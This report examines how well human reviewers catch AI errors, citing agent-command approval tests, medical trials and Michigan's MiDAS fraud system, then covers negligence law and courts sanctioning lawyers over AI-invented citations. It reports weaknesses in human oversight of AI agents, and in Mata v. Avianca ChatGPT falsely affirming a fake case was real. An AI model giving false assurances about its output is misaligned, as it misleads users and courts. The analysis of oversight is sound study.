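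An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it published these results while making auto mode the default. The testers may also have cared less about a test environment than they would about their own code. Even so, their rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

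Many users stop approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Those experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

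People accept AI output less readily in some other settings. At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted to patients' messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). This may be because ignoring a draft doesn't slow a busy doctor down, while refusing a command holds up a programmer's work.

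### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is partly a way of saving effort. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. A record of correct answers probably strengthens the bias, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten good suggestions. Fluent text may strengthen it further, but *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly.

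Attention also fades when errors are rare. Our firm's reviewer sees 500 letters a day, of which about five are wrong, so approving every letter unread would be right 99% of the time. In the medical experiments, 30% to 50% of the altered suggestions were wrong, and doctors who keep finding mistakes have a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary requests, which is closer to routine review, and their catch rate was the lowest. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole difference in catch rates to how rare the errors were.

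Lack of time makes each of these problems worse. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, said of decisions to ban Gmail accounts that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025). More time doesn't fully solve these problems, however. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

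A reviewer may also spot an error and let it pass because disagreeing is risky. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, who saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Fear of a lawsuit may have a similar effect on doctors, since jurors in mock trials have judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality when an AI had flagged it.

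Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time can't correct an error that the available evidence doesn't reveal. This happened on a large scale in Michigan.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment benefit claims. MiDAS made some findings fully automatically and started other cases that an investigator then handled. The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

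| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. Press coverage often gives an error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) took from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement with people MiDAS had wrongly accused, according to Ford School (2024).

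The error rate was much lower when humans were involved, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the investigators, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them. If both groups started with the same share of wrong accusations and investigators dropped no sound ones, a fall in the error rate from 85% to 44% would mean that they threw out about six in every seven wrong accusations. If the referred cases were stronger from the start, the investigators may have caught very few. Either way, nearly 10,000 findings were wrong despite some human involvement.

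Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published halfway through the agency's review of cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her wages of $500 in every week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. An investigator who sees only the average will accept the computer's result. To correct the mistake, he needs a weekly breakdown from her employer, which the agency said was often difficult to get. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant.

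The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. That change alone would not have solved the wage problem, because it had also affected findings that involved staff. The US Department of Labor removed the cause by disallowing the averaging.

### Green's critique of required oversight

Green (2021) argues that people can't perform the oversight that laws on government algorithms require of them, and that requiring it makes flawed systems appear legitimate. A government agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a human will check it. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the human reviewer and avoid responsibility for choosing or building the system.

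Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human checks work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The experiments better support the first part of his argument if it means that people often fail, rather than that they always do. Some doctors rejected bad advice, and experience helped. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* lists other successes, such as drivers who took over when an autonomous car was getting into danger and child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm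 worked. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, proposes using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that specific case.

In practice, this is close to the first stage of Green's proposal. The main disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is poor. Those who want to keep human review can look for ways to raise the catch rate, while Green would require the agency to show that its checks work before it uses the algorithm. His concern about legitimacy would also remain even if reviewers improved enough to catch, say, 60% of errors, because the agency could still blame them for the other 40%.

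### Ways to raise the catch rate

One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. They can't anchor on a suggestion they haven't seen, but the effect wears off once they see it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms first and then reassessed them with AI output. When they changed a rating, they did so about equally often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

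Recording the first judgment still lets a deployer count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer. However, the AI then saves little labour, because a case handler who decides a customer's claim before opening the AI's letter has already done most of the work. Our firm could probably do this only for a sample of letters, or for the most serious ones.

Reviewing fewer cases costs less and may catch more errors. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that long sessions make review worse. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. They may well read one plan more carefully than the fiftieth command, though they often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. A tired team that reads all of our firm's letters could therefore catch fewer errors than an alert team that reads 500 well-chosen ones.

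Giving reviewers fewer cases would not eliminate mistakes. Even early in a session, 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, and the doctors in Pakistan made mistakes with only six cases. Reviewing fewer cases also means relying on the method that selects them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that supports attaching warning signs to particular outputs. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training were given six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Their reasoning scores were on average 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the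 true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

The ratings averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families, so the doctors were using a second automated check to decide how far to trust the first. The light could be green for a mistake that all the models shared. General warnings seem less effective. The clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment knew that their system was unreliable, and the Joint Research Centre's participants knew that theirs could discriminate, but neither group was told which answers to doubt.

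Our firm could also plant errors during routine supervision by adding 50 wrong letters to a month's work, counting how many the reviewers catch and removing the rest before posting. If they caught 35, the true catch rate for such letters would probably be between 56% and 81%, which is a much better basis than an assumption. The planted letters would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, including plausible but wrong refusals that reviewers can spot only by checking the customer's file. If the planted errors were too obvious, the test would overstate how many real ones reviewers catch.

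It is less clear that these tests make people more attentive. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still missed most of the dangerous commands, although nobody had told them to look for planted ones. Reviewers who expect such tests and learn afterwards what they missed might do better. The feedback would also address one complaint from the Joint Research Centre's participants. The tests would give the deployer a written record of how many errors its reviewers miss, which a claimant's lawyer may later ask to see.

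## How much review counts as reasonable care in negligence

A firm isn't negligent merely because its own tests show that its reviewers miss 30% of planted errors. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English law imposes liability for failing to make a reasonable choice, not simply for making the wrong one. A court would therefore consider how the firm decided to supervise the system, what better supervision would have cost and which errors the firm could have expected.

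### Where supervision enters a claim

The level of supervision usually has little effect on the first element of negligence, the duty of care. A hospital owes its patients a duty whether a doctor or a machine reads their scans. When the loss is purely financial, however, the firm's statements about its checks could help the customer show that the firm assumed responsibility towards her. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the UKJT thinks a business would generally be liable for a chatbot's false information if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf or implied that its statements were correct. A line in the refusal letter saying that the claims team had checked it might have a similar effect.

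The UKJT statement most relevant to breach concerns AI that acts autonomously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's view that the developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from such acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability also depends on the AI's capabilities and limits, its autonomy, and the supervision it had or should have had, so providing no supervision would not by itself excuse a firm. Our firm would need to check refusals more closely if the system were known to misread policy exclusions, for example, or if it posted letters itself instead of drafting them for a case handler.

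Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the UKJT reaches this view while discussing causation. A knife manufacturer isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI's autonomous act resembles such a decision, but if it broke the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. Our firm therefore can't expect to escape liability by arguing that the system, not the firm, decided to refuse the claim. The customer presumably still has to prove that the firm owed a duty and breached it.

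Berz notes that a defendant can be liable without foreseeing the exact error, although a remote possibility of injury isn't enough. Language models are well known for producing fluent false statements, so our firm could hardly call one unforeseeable. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication can be a calculable result of a model's architecture and input, which would make it an engineering risk rather than an accident.

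A claimant's own carelessness can reduce her damages but never eliminate them. The UKJT's examples of such carelessness include ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to intervene when errors first emerged. Mills & Reeve report that the UKJT considers this defence less likely to succeed against non-commercial users, so our firm shouldn't rely on its customers to do its checking.

### Professional standards and the duty to use AI

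Professionals must use reasonable care and skill, which courts judge by the standard of competent members of the same profession. The UKJT says that a professional who doesn't oversee an AI system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". A professional may also be negligent before any output exists, for example by using a system from an untested supplier without investigating it, or by not testing whether it suits the task.

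The same duty can require a professional to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the UKJT's examples. One is a radiologist who doesn't use an extremely effective tumour-detection system available at reasonable cost. Another is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies and fraud among similar transactions that are too numerous for people to practically review one by one.

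Suppose the auditor's client made two million payments in a year and 25 were fraudulent. Reviewing every payment at three minutes each would take 100,000 hours, and a random sample of 500 would have only a 0.6% chance of including any of the 25. An AI could examine every payment and flag unusual ones for the auditor, so reasonable care here would probably mean flagged review by this method. People would still do part of the work, and the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, includes human review among the safeguards in its guidance on generative and agentic AI.

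Whether failing to use AI is a breach depends on professional guidance and on expert evidence about what competent people in the field do, and both change over time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that once a tool outperforms people at an acceptable cost, using it becomes an obligation. It cites enforcement against two Australian companies, the bank Westpac and the casino operator Crown, in which the lack of adequate automated systems was itself the contravention. These were regulatory cases, so they apply to negligence only by analogy.

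### The Learned Hand test

American lawyers often weigh precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about human supervision. A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He reasoned that a party should take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. He held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours in a busy harbour. English courts weigh similar factors, together with the social value of the defendant's activity, but Berz describes their approach as a framework for judgment and not a formula.

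The test works best when it compares the cost of each extra precaution with the extra harm it prevents. Suppose a check costs our firm $2, which pays for about three minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour. Flagged review then costs $1,000 a month and catches 42 of the 100 errors, while full review costs $20,000 and catches 70. Moving from flagged to full review costs another $19,000 and catches 28 more errors, at about $680 each. The test requires the move only if an average error costs more than that.

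Flagged review would prevent 60% of the harm that full review would prevent, at a twentieth of the price. Moving from flagged to full review would cost another $19,000 and save only $11,200. A claimant's lawyer might prefer to compare full review with no review at all. On that comparison full review looks worthwhile, because it costs $286 for each error stopped and an average error costs $400.

| Change in supervision | Extra cost a month | Extra errors stopped | Average loss above which the test requires it |
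|---|---|---|---|
| From no review to flagged review | $1,000 | 42 | $24 |
| From flagged to full review | $19,000 | 28 | $680 |
| The same, if only 0.1% of letters are wrong | $19,000 | 2.8 | $6,800 |
| The same, with 1% wrong but a catch rate of 50% under full review | $19,000 | 8 | $2,400 |
| Adding a check of all 50 letters that cancel health cover, two of them wrong | $100 | 1.4 | $71 |

A more accurate system needs less human checking under this test, because each check prevents less harm. Reviewer fatigue also reduces the amount of checking required, since a firm gets little for its $19,000 if tired reviewers miss half of the errors. The last row is the most useful to a claimant. She only has to show that the firm should have read letters like hers, not every letter, and wrongly losing health cover can easily cost more than $71.

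Cheap automated checks can lower the cost of finding each error. Suppose a second AI system reads the 9,500 unflagged letters for two cents each and passes 200 of them to staff, including 10 of the 40 wrong ones. If the staff recognise seven of those errors, the total cost is $590, or about $84 per error found. A firm that could defend not paying $680 per error might find it much harder to defend not paying $84.

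### Limits of the formula

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that nobody can properly define the burden B when a system is opaque. If a hospital uses AI because it detects patterns that people can't see, a clinician has no way to verify its output. One could conclude that the burden is infinite, so skipping the check is never negligent. Htin also worries that courts will infer from an accident that somebody omitted a precaution.

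Berz finds a related problem with P. A doctor may know how often a system is wrong across thousands of patients without knowing how likely it is to be wrong about the patient in front of her. Berz concludes that the law can't require what nobody can meaningfully evaluate.

Opacity is a smaller obstacle for some deployers than these arguments suggest. Our firm can't see why its model refuses a claim, but its staff can check the letter against the policy and the customer's file, and estimate the error rate from a random sample. A hospital can compare the AI's past results with later biopsies, even if no doctor could have checked the scan on the day. The difficulty is greatest when nobody ever learns the right answer, or when a patient differs from the people the developer tested the system on.

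The formula also requires a monetary value for every loss. This is simple for interest on a loan, but the only monetary values for a missed cancer are the conventional sums that courts award as damages. An average can also hide who bears the harm. Berz objects that a system may improve care overall while putting minorities or patients with rare conditions at greater risk of misdiagnosis.

Measuring such groups separately partly answers this objection. Suppose 30 of our firm's 100 wrong letters go to the 300 customers who write in Polish. The error rate for those customers is 10%, compared with 0.7% for everyone else. Reading all 300 letters would cost $600 and stop 21 errors, or about $29 per error, so the test could require it even if the harm from each error were too small to justify reviewing every letter. But the firm would first have to know about the difference in error rates. Equality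 law also doesn't generally accept cost alone as a reason for leaving that difference in place.

Htin would keep negligence but define the burden through specific processes. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work for human attention, for example by having reviewers record their own reasoning first and training them on how the system fails. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues similarly that a developer's use of easily circumvented safeguards is evidence of breach when sturdier ones were feasible. Nominal review would offer little defence under either approach.

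### Known errors and unkept policies

A firm that samples its letters and finds errors can no longer say it didn't know about them. Berz notes that English law holds a defendant to any relevant knowledge it has beyond the ordinary. Htin makes the same point about shared databases of AI failures, where enough reports turn a previously unforeseeable risk into a known one.

Knowing about one error also makes it cheaper to correct the others. Once a reviewer has recognised one of the 100 wrongly refused flood claims, the firm can find and read the rest for about $200, instead of reading all 10,000 letters. That is $2 for each error, which is less than almost any loss a wrong refusal would cause. If the firm found the fault in March and did nothing, it would struggle to defend a wrong refusal it sent in April.

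Never taking a sample would be a risky way for a firm to avoid this problem, because the UKJT's wording covers supervision that somebody should have exercised. A claimant can therefore argue that a reasonable firm would have sampled and found the fault. The firm would then face much the same claim without having had the chance to correct anything.

Claimants can also use a written policy against a firm that doesn't follow it. Suppose the policy requires an employee to check every refusal above £5,000 against the customer's file, but staff check only one in ten. Courts generally treat an internal policy as evidence rather than as the legal standard, since otherwise firms would be safer promising less. The policy is still damaging evidence because it suggests that the firm foresaw the risk and considered the check affordable. Berz describes a similar approach to clinical guidelines, where a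 doctor who departs from an established protocol must explain why to avoid an inference of negligence. If the firm described its policy to customers, they may also be able to sue on it as a promise.

The consequences could be stricter if a regulator required the policy. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety law counts as a breach if the law was designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that deployers file a record of how closely they will monitor a system and when the system's authority to act expires. If regulation required such a record, a deployer that ignored an alarm would have broken its own filed standard, and a court would not need to decide whether ignoring the alarm was reasonable.

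### Would the missing review have caught the error?

English courts decide on the balance of probabilities whether a missing review would have made a difference. A customer recovers her whole loss if the review would more likely than not have prevented it, and usually nothing otherwise.

Measured catch rates make this a real obstacle. If the firm should have read every letter, she would normally succeed with a catch rate of 70%. But a rate of 40% is well within the range that researchers have found, and the firm could then argue that a reviewer would probably have missed the mistake anyway. If that argument succeeded, reviewers' poor performance would protect a firm that used no reviewers at all.

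The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, but said she wouldn't have intubated him even if she had come. The judges held that this decision would not itself have been negligent, because a responsible body of doctors would have made the same choice, so the claim failed. By analogy, our firm can't defend itself by arguing that its reviewer would have carelessly missed the error, but it can rely on evidence that a careful reviewer might have missed it too.

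The outcome also depends on which type of review was missing. If the firm should have read a 5% random sample, there was only a 3.5% chance that a reviewer would have read the customer's own letter and recognised the mistake, so she would almost certainly fail on that basis. Her case would be stronger if the mistake was part of a repeated fault, because a month's sample would very probably include at least one of the 100 flood refusals, and there is a 70% chance that the reviewer would know the exclusion. A customer refused in the third month could therefore argue that sampling in the first month would have led the firm to correct the system before it wrote to her, but a customer refused in the first week could not.

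Under the flagged review in our example, the average chance of catching an error is 42%, which is also too low. But the customer can rely on facts about her own letter instead of the average. If the missing rule would have flagged every refusal above £5,000 and hers was for £8,000, a reviewer would certainly have received it, and only the catch rate remains in dispute.

Such percentages may not persuade a judge by themselves. Berz writes that judges are persistently reluctant to accept statistics about a group as proof of what caused one person's harm. According to Mills & Reeve, the UKJT expects experts to help by rerunning prompts and varying the scenario to see how the AI reached its output. The parties could test human review similarly, by mixing the disputed letter with others and giving them to competent reviewers.

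These experiments depend on records. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises parties to consider early whether audit logs, testing documents and similar material exist and how to preserve them. Berz argues that when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, courts may infer that the information would have hurt its case. A firm that can't show what its reviewers saw may therefore lose an argument it could have won with good records.

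### Early claims and the mock-juror experiments

In the best-known ruling on carelessness with AI, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for its chatbot's false information about fares, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* reports that a New York trial court let negligence and product-liability claims over the design of ByteDance's algorithms survive a motion to dismiss. The court did not decide whether ByteDance had been careless.

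NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol for this and reports no outcomes, so the claims are best treated as pending.

With so few judgments, researchers have turned to mock jurors. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the US public to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant read one version of one case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

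| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when an AI had found the abnormality. Information about the AI's errors strengthened the defence, although much less in the cancer case. Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), explains that people often assume AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they know it doesn't. A deployer's records of its system's mistakes could therefore help to defend a reviewer who overruled the system, as well as help a claimant.

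In 2026 the same group tested whether the way radiologists work affects liability. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% of participants sided with the patient after a single reading and 52.9% after two.

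The second reading made no difference to the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants seem to have rewarded the more careful process, as negligence law broadly requires. The experiment can't show whether the number of readings mattered or whether it was enough that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

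These results may also encourage defensive medicine. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, said radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests.

Other experiments concerned treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with answers collected in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. The case involved a chemotherapy dose, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether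 other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice an average reasonableness rating of 5.45, and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German doctors gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, both groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about the same. The German doctors' answers matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Even the lowest averages were above the middle of the scale, so rejecting the AI's standard recommendation made a doctor look somewhat less reasonable but not plainly careless.

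All of these participants read short written cases and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. The results apply least directly to England, where judges decide negligence claims without a jury.

### Whether a doctor must defer to a better system

A doctor who disagrees with an AI's output can face liability whether she accepts or overrides it. BMJ Future Health (2026) gives an example from thyroid imaging. Accepting an algorithm's output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but if the doctor overrides it and the algorithm proves correct, she could be liable for delaying cancer treatment.

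By 2026 some writers were questioning whether doctors should make the final decision. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in the medical journal JAMA by the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others. They argue that AI already outperforms doctors at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse. The American Medical Association in effect replied with a framework for the profession, in which it insists that doctors remain central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

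Review could make results worse. Suppose our firm's reviewer recognises 70 of the 100 wrong letters but also rejects 1% of the 9,900 good ones. If she replaces every good letter she rejects with a wrong one, she corrects 70 mistakes and creates 99. If the system's error rate were only 0.1%, she would correct seven and create about 100. A reviewer therefore has to be more selective about overruling a more accurate system.

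English law judges a doctor's care against professional opinion rather than by comparing accuracy. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a professional habit that new technology has made indefensible. American law has been moving the same way. Medical Economics (2025) describes the American Law Institute's first restatement of medical malpractice law, approved in 2024, as a shift from customary practice towards reasonable care. In both countries, following customary practice probably gives doctors who ignore AI less protection than it once did.

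Berz argues that a doctor should not be obliged to follow an AI just because it performs better on average. The system must also have regulatory approval and suit the patient, and a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation. If these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the recommendation should have to explain why, and unease alone would not be enough. Otherwise, the doctor remains free to decide whether to follow it.

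One of Berz's reasons is that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. This is a good point about causation, because the claimant must show what would have happened in her own case. It is less persuasive on breach, because the standard of care is objective and a doctor can't lower it by being worse than average. A doctor who relies on being better than average would also need evidence of her results. In a study of 2,100 written cases that Berz cites, groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors, but groups that combined humans and AI did better still because humans and AI made different mistakes. This evidence doesn't clearly favour letting AI decide alone.

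Following the AI can also be negligent. Berz gives the example of a doctor who stops investigating after an approved tool fails to flag a brain tumour. Relying on an endorsed tool would ordinarily be reasonable, but not if the doctor used it outside its intended scope or ignored other evidence that contradicted it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that adopting an inadequately validated tool too early could be negligent.

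*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to compare results instead of asking who deferred to whom. An AI would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or AI, who does the same task. Suppose humans make 80% of the decisions and cause 10 injuries per 1,000, while AI makes the rest and causes 4 per 1,000. The average is 8.8, so a system that causes 6 would pass. If AI later made 80% of the decisions, the average would fall to 5.2 and the same system would fail. Human review would count only to the extent that it reduced injuries, so a deployer with an excellent system and no reviewers could meet the standard.

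## Checking AI work in legal practice, from citations to large document sets

Lawyers check AI output to two standards. They must check every citation in a brief they file, however reliable the software that drafted it. When they have to search a million emails for evidence, they may let software discard most of them unread if they test a random sample of the discarded ones. Courts in the United States and England accept both practices, sometimes in the same lawsuit.

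### The signer's duty

American federal courts make whoever signs or files a document responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a written motion or similar paper certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She also certifies that the paper's legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will after further investigation. A judge may sanction a lawyer who breaks the rule, but only as severely as deterrence requires. Her firm normally shares responsibility for the violation.

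The best-known case on AI citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers researched the law with ChatGPT, which produced several fake decisions, and a colleague signed the filing without checking them. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because the lawyers kept defending the cases after the airline and the court could not find them.

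England has no single equivalent of Rule 11. Barristers and solicitors instead owe professional duties not to mislead the court or advance points that aren't properly arguable. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, concluded in an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), that a lawyer who relies on invented authorities in court breaches these duties. The court can respond with a public admonition, a costs order, a referral to the lawyer's regulator or, in serious cases, contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

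The High Court set out these powers in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a homelessness claim against a London council. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a claim for £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them.

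The signer is therefore responsible for research done by a colleague, a client or a machine. In *Mata*, the signature was a nominal review because the lawyer who signed the filing did not examine the authorities it cited.

### What the check must cover

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main public list of these rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the software company Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October.

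These totals are a poor measure of how often lawyers' checks fail. Charlotin mostly lists cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so the list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI either, so an error rate can't be calculated.

The rulings are more useful as evidence of what counts as a check. In a patent case against the retailer Overstock, an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) describes how several lawyers let invented citations through. One never looked at the documents before his side filed them. Another received the drafts on the day they were due and read them all, but checked no citations because none drew his attention. In effect, he did a flagged review in which he would check only citations that struck him as unusual, and invented citations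 usually look normal. The main author of one brief had not checked its AI citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*. The judge let the team delete the false citations from that brief but not replace them.

Lawyers need to check the quotations, legal rules and facts in AI output, as well as whether the cited cases exist. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, decided in May 2026, a court in Alabama removed a lawyer from the case over four false quotations from ChatGPT, barred the lawyer from the court for six months and made a referral to the state bar, according to Charlotin. The next day, in *Cork v Smith*, an English judge publicly admonished a lawyer over invented legal rules and referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal,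 as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports.

A firm's AI policy may help protect the firm, but the lawyer who signs a filing still has to check it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist and tried to correct them by deleting the quotation marks, which left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and imposed no penalty on the firm. According to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*, the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) disqualified three lawyers whose firm also had AI policies, because she thought that fines and embarrassment had failed to deter others.

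False citations can also hurt clients. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal court in Oregon sanctioned both the lawyers and their client over false citations in a dispute about a family winery. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions, which decide a lawsuit without a trial, because a lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings. The judge did not object to using AI for research, according to the National Law Review.

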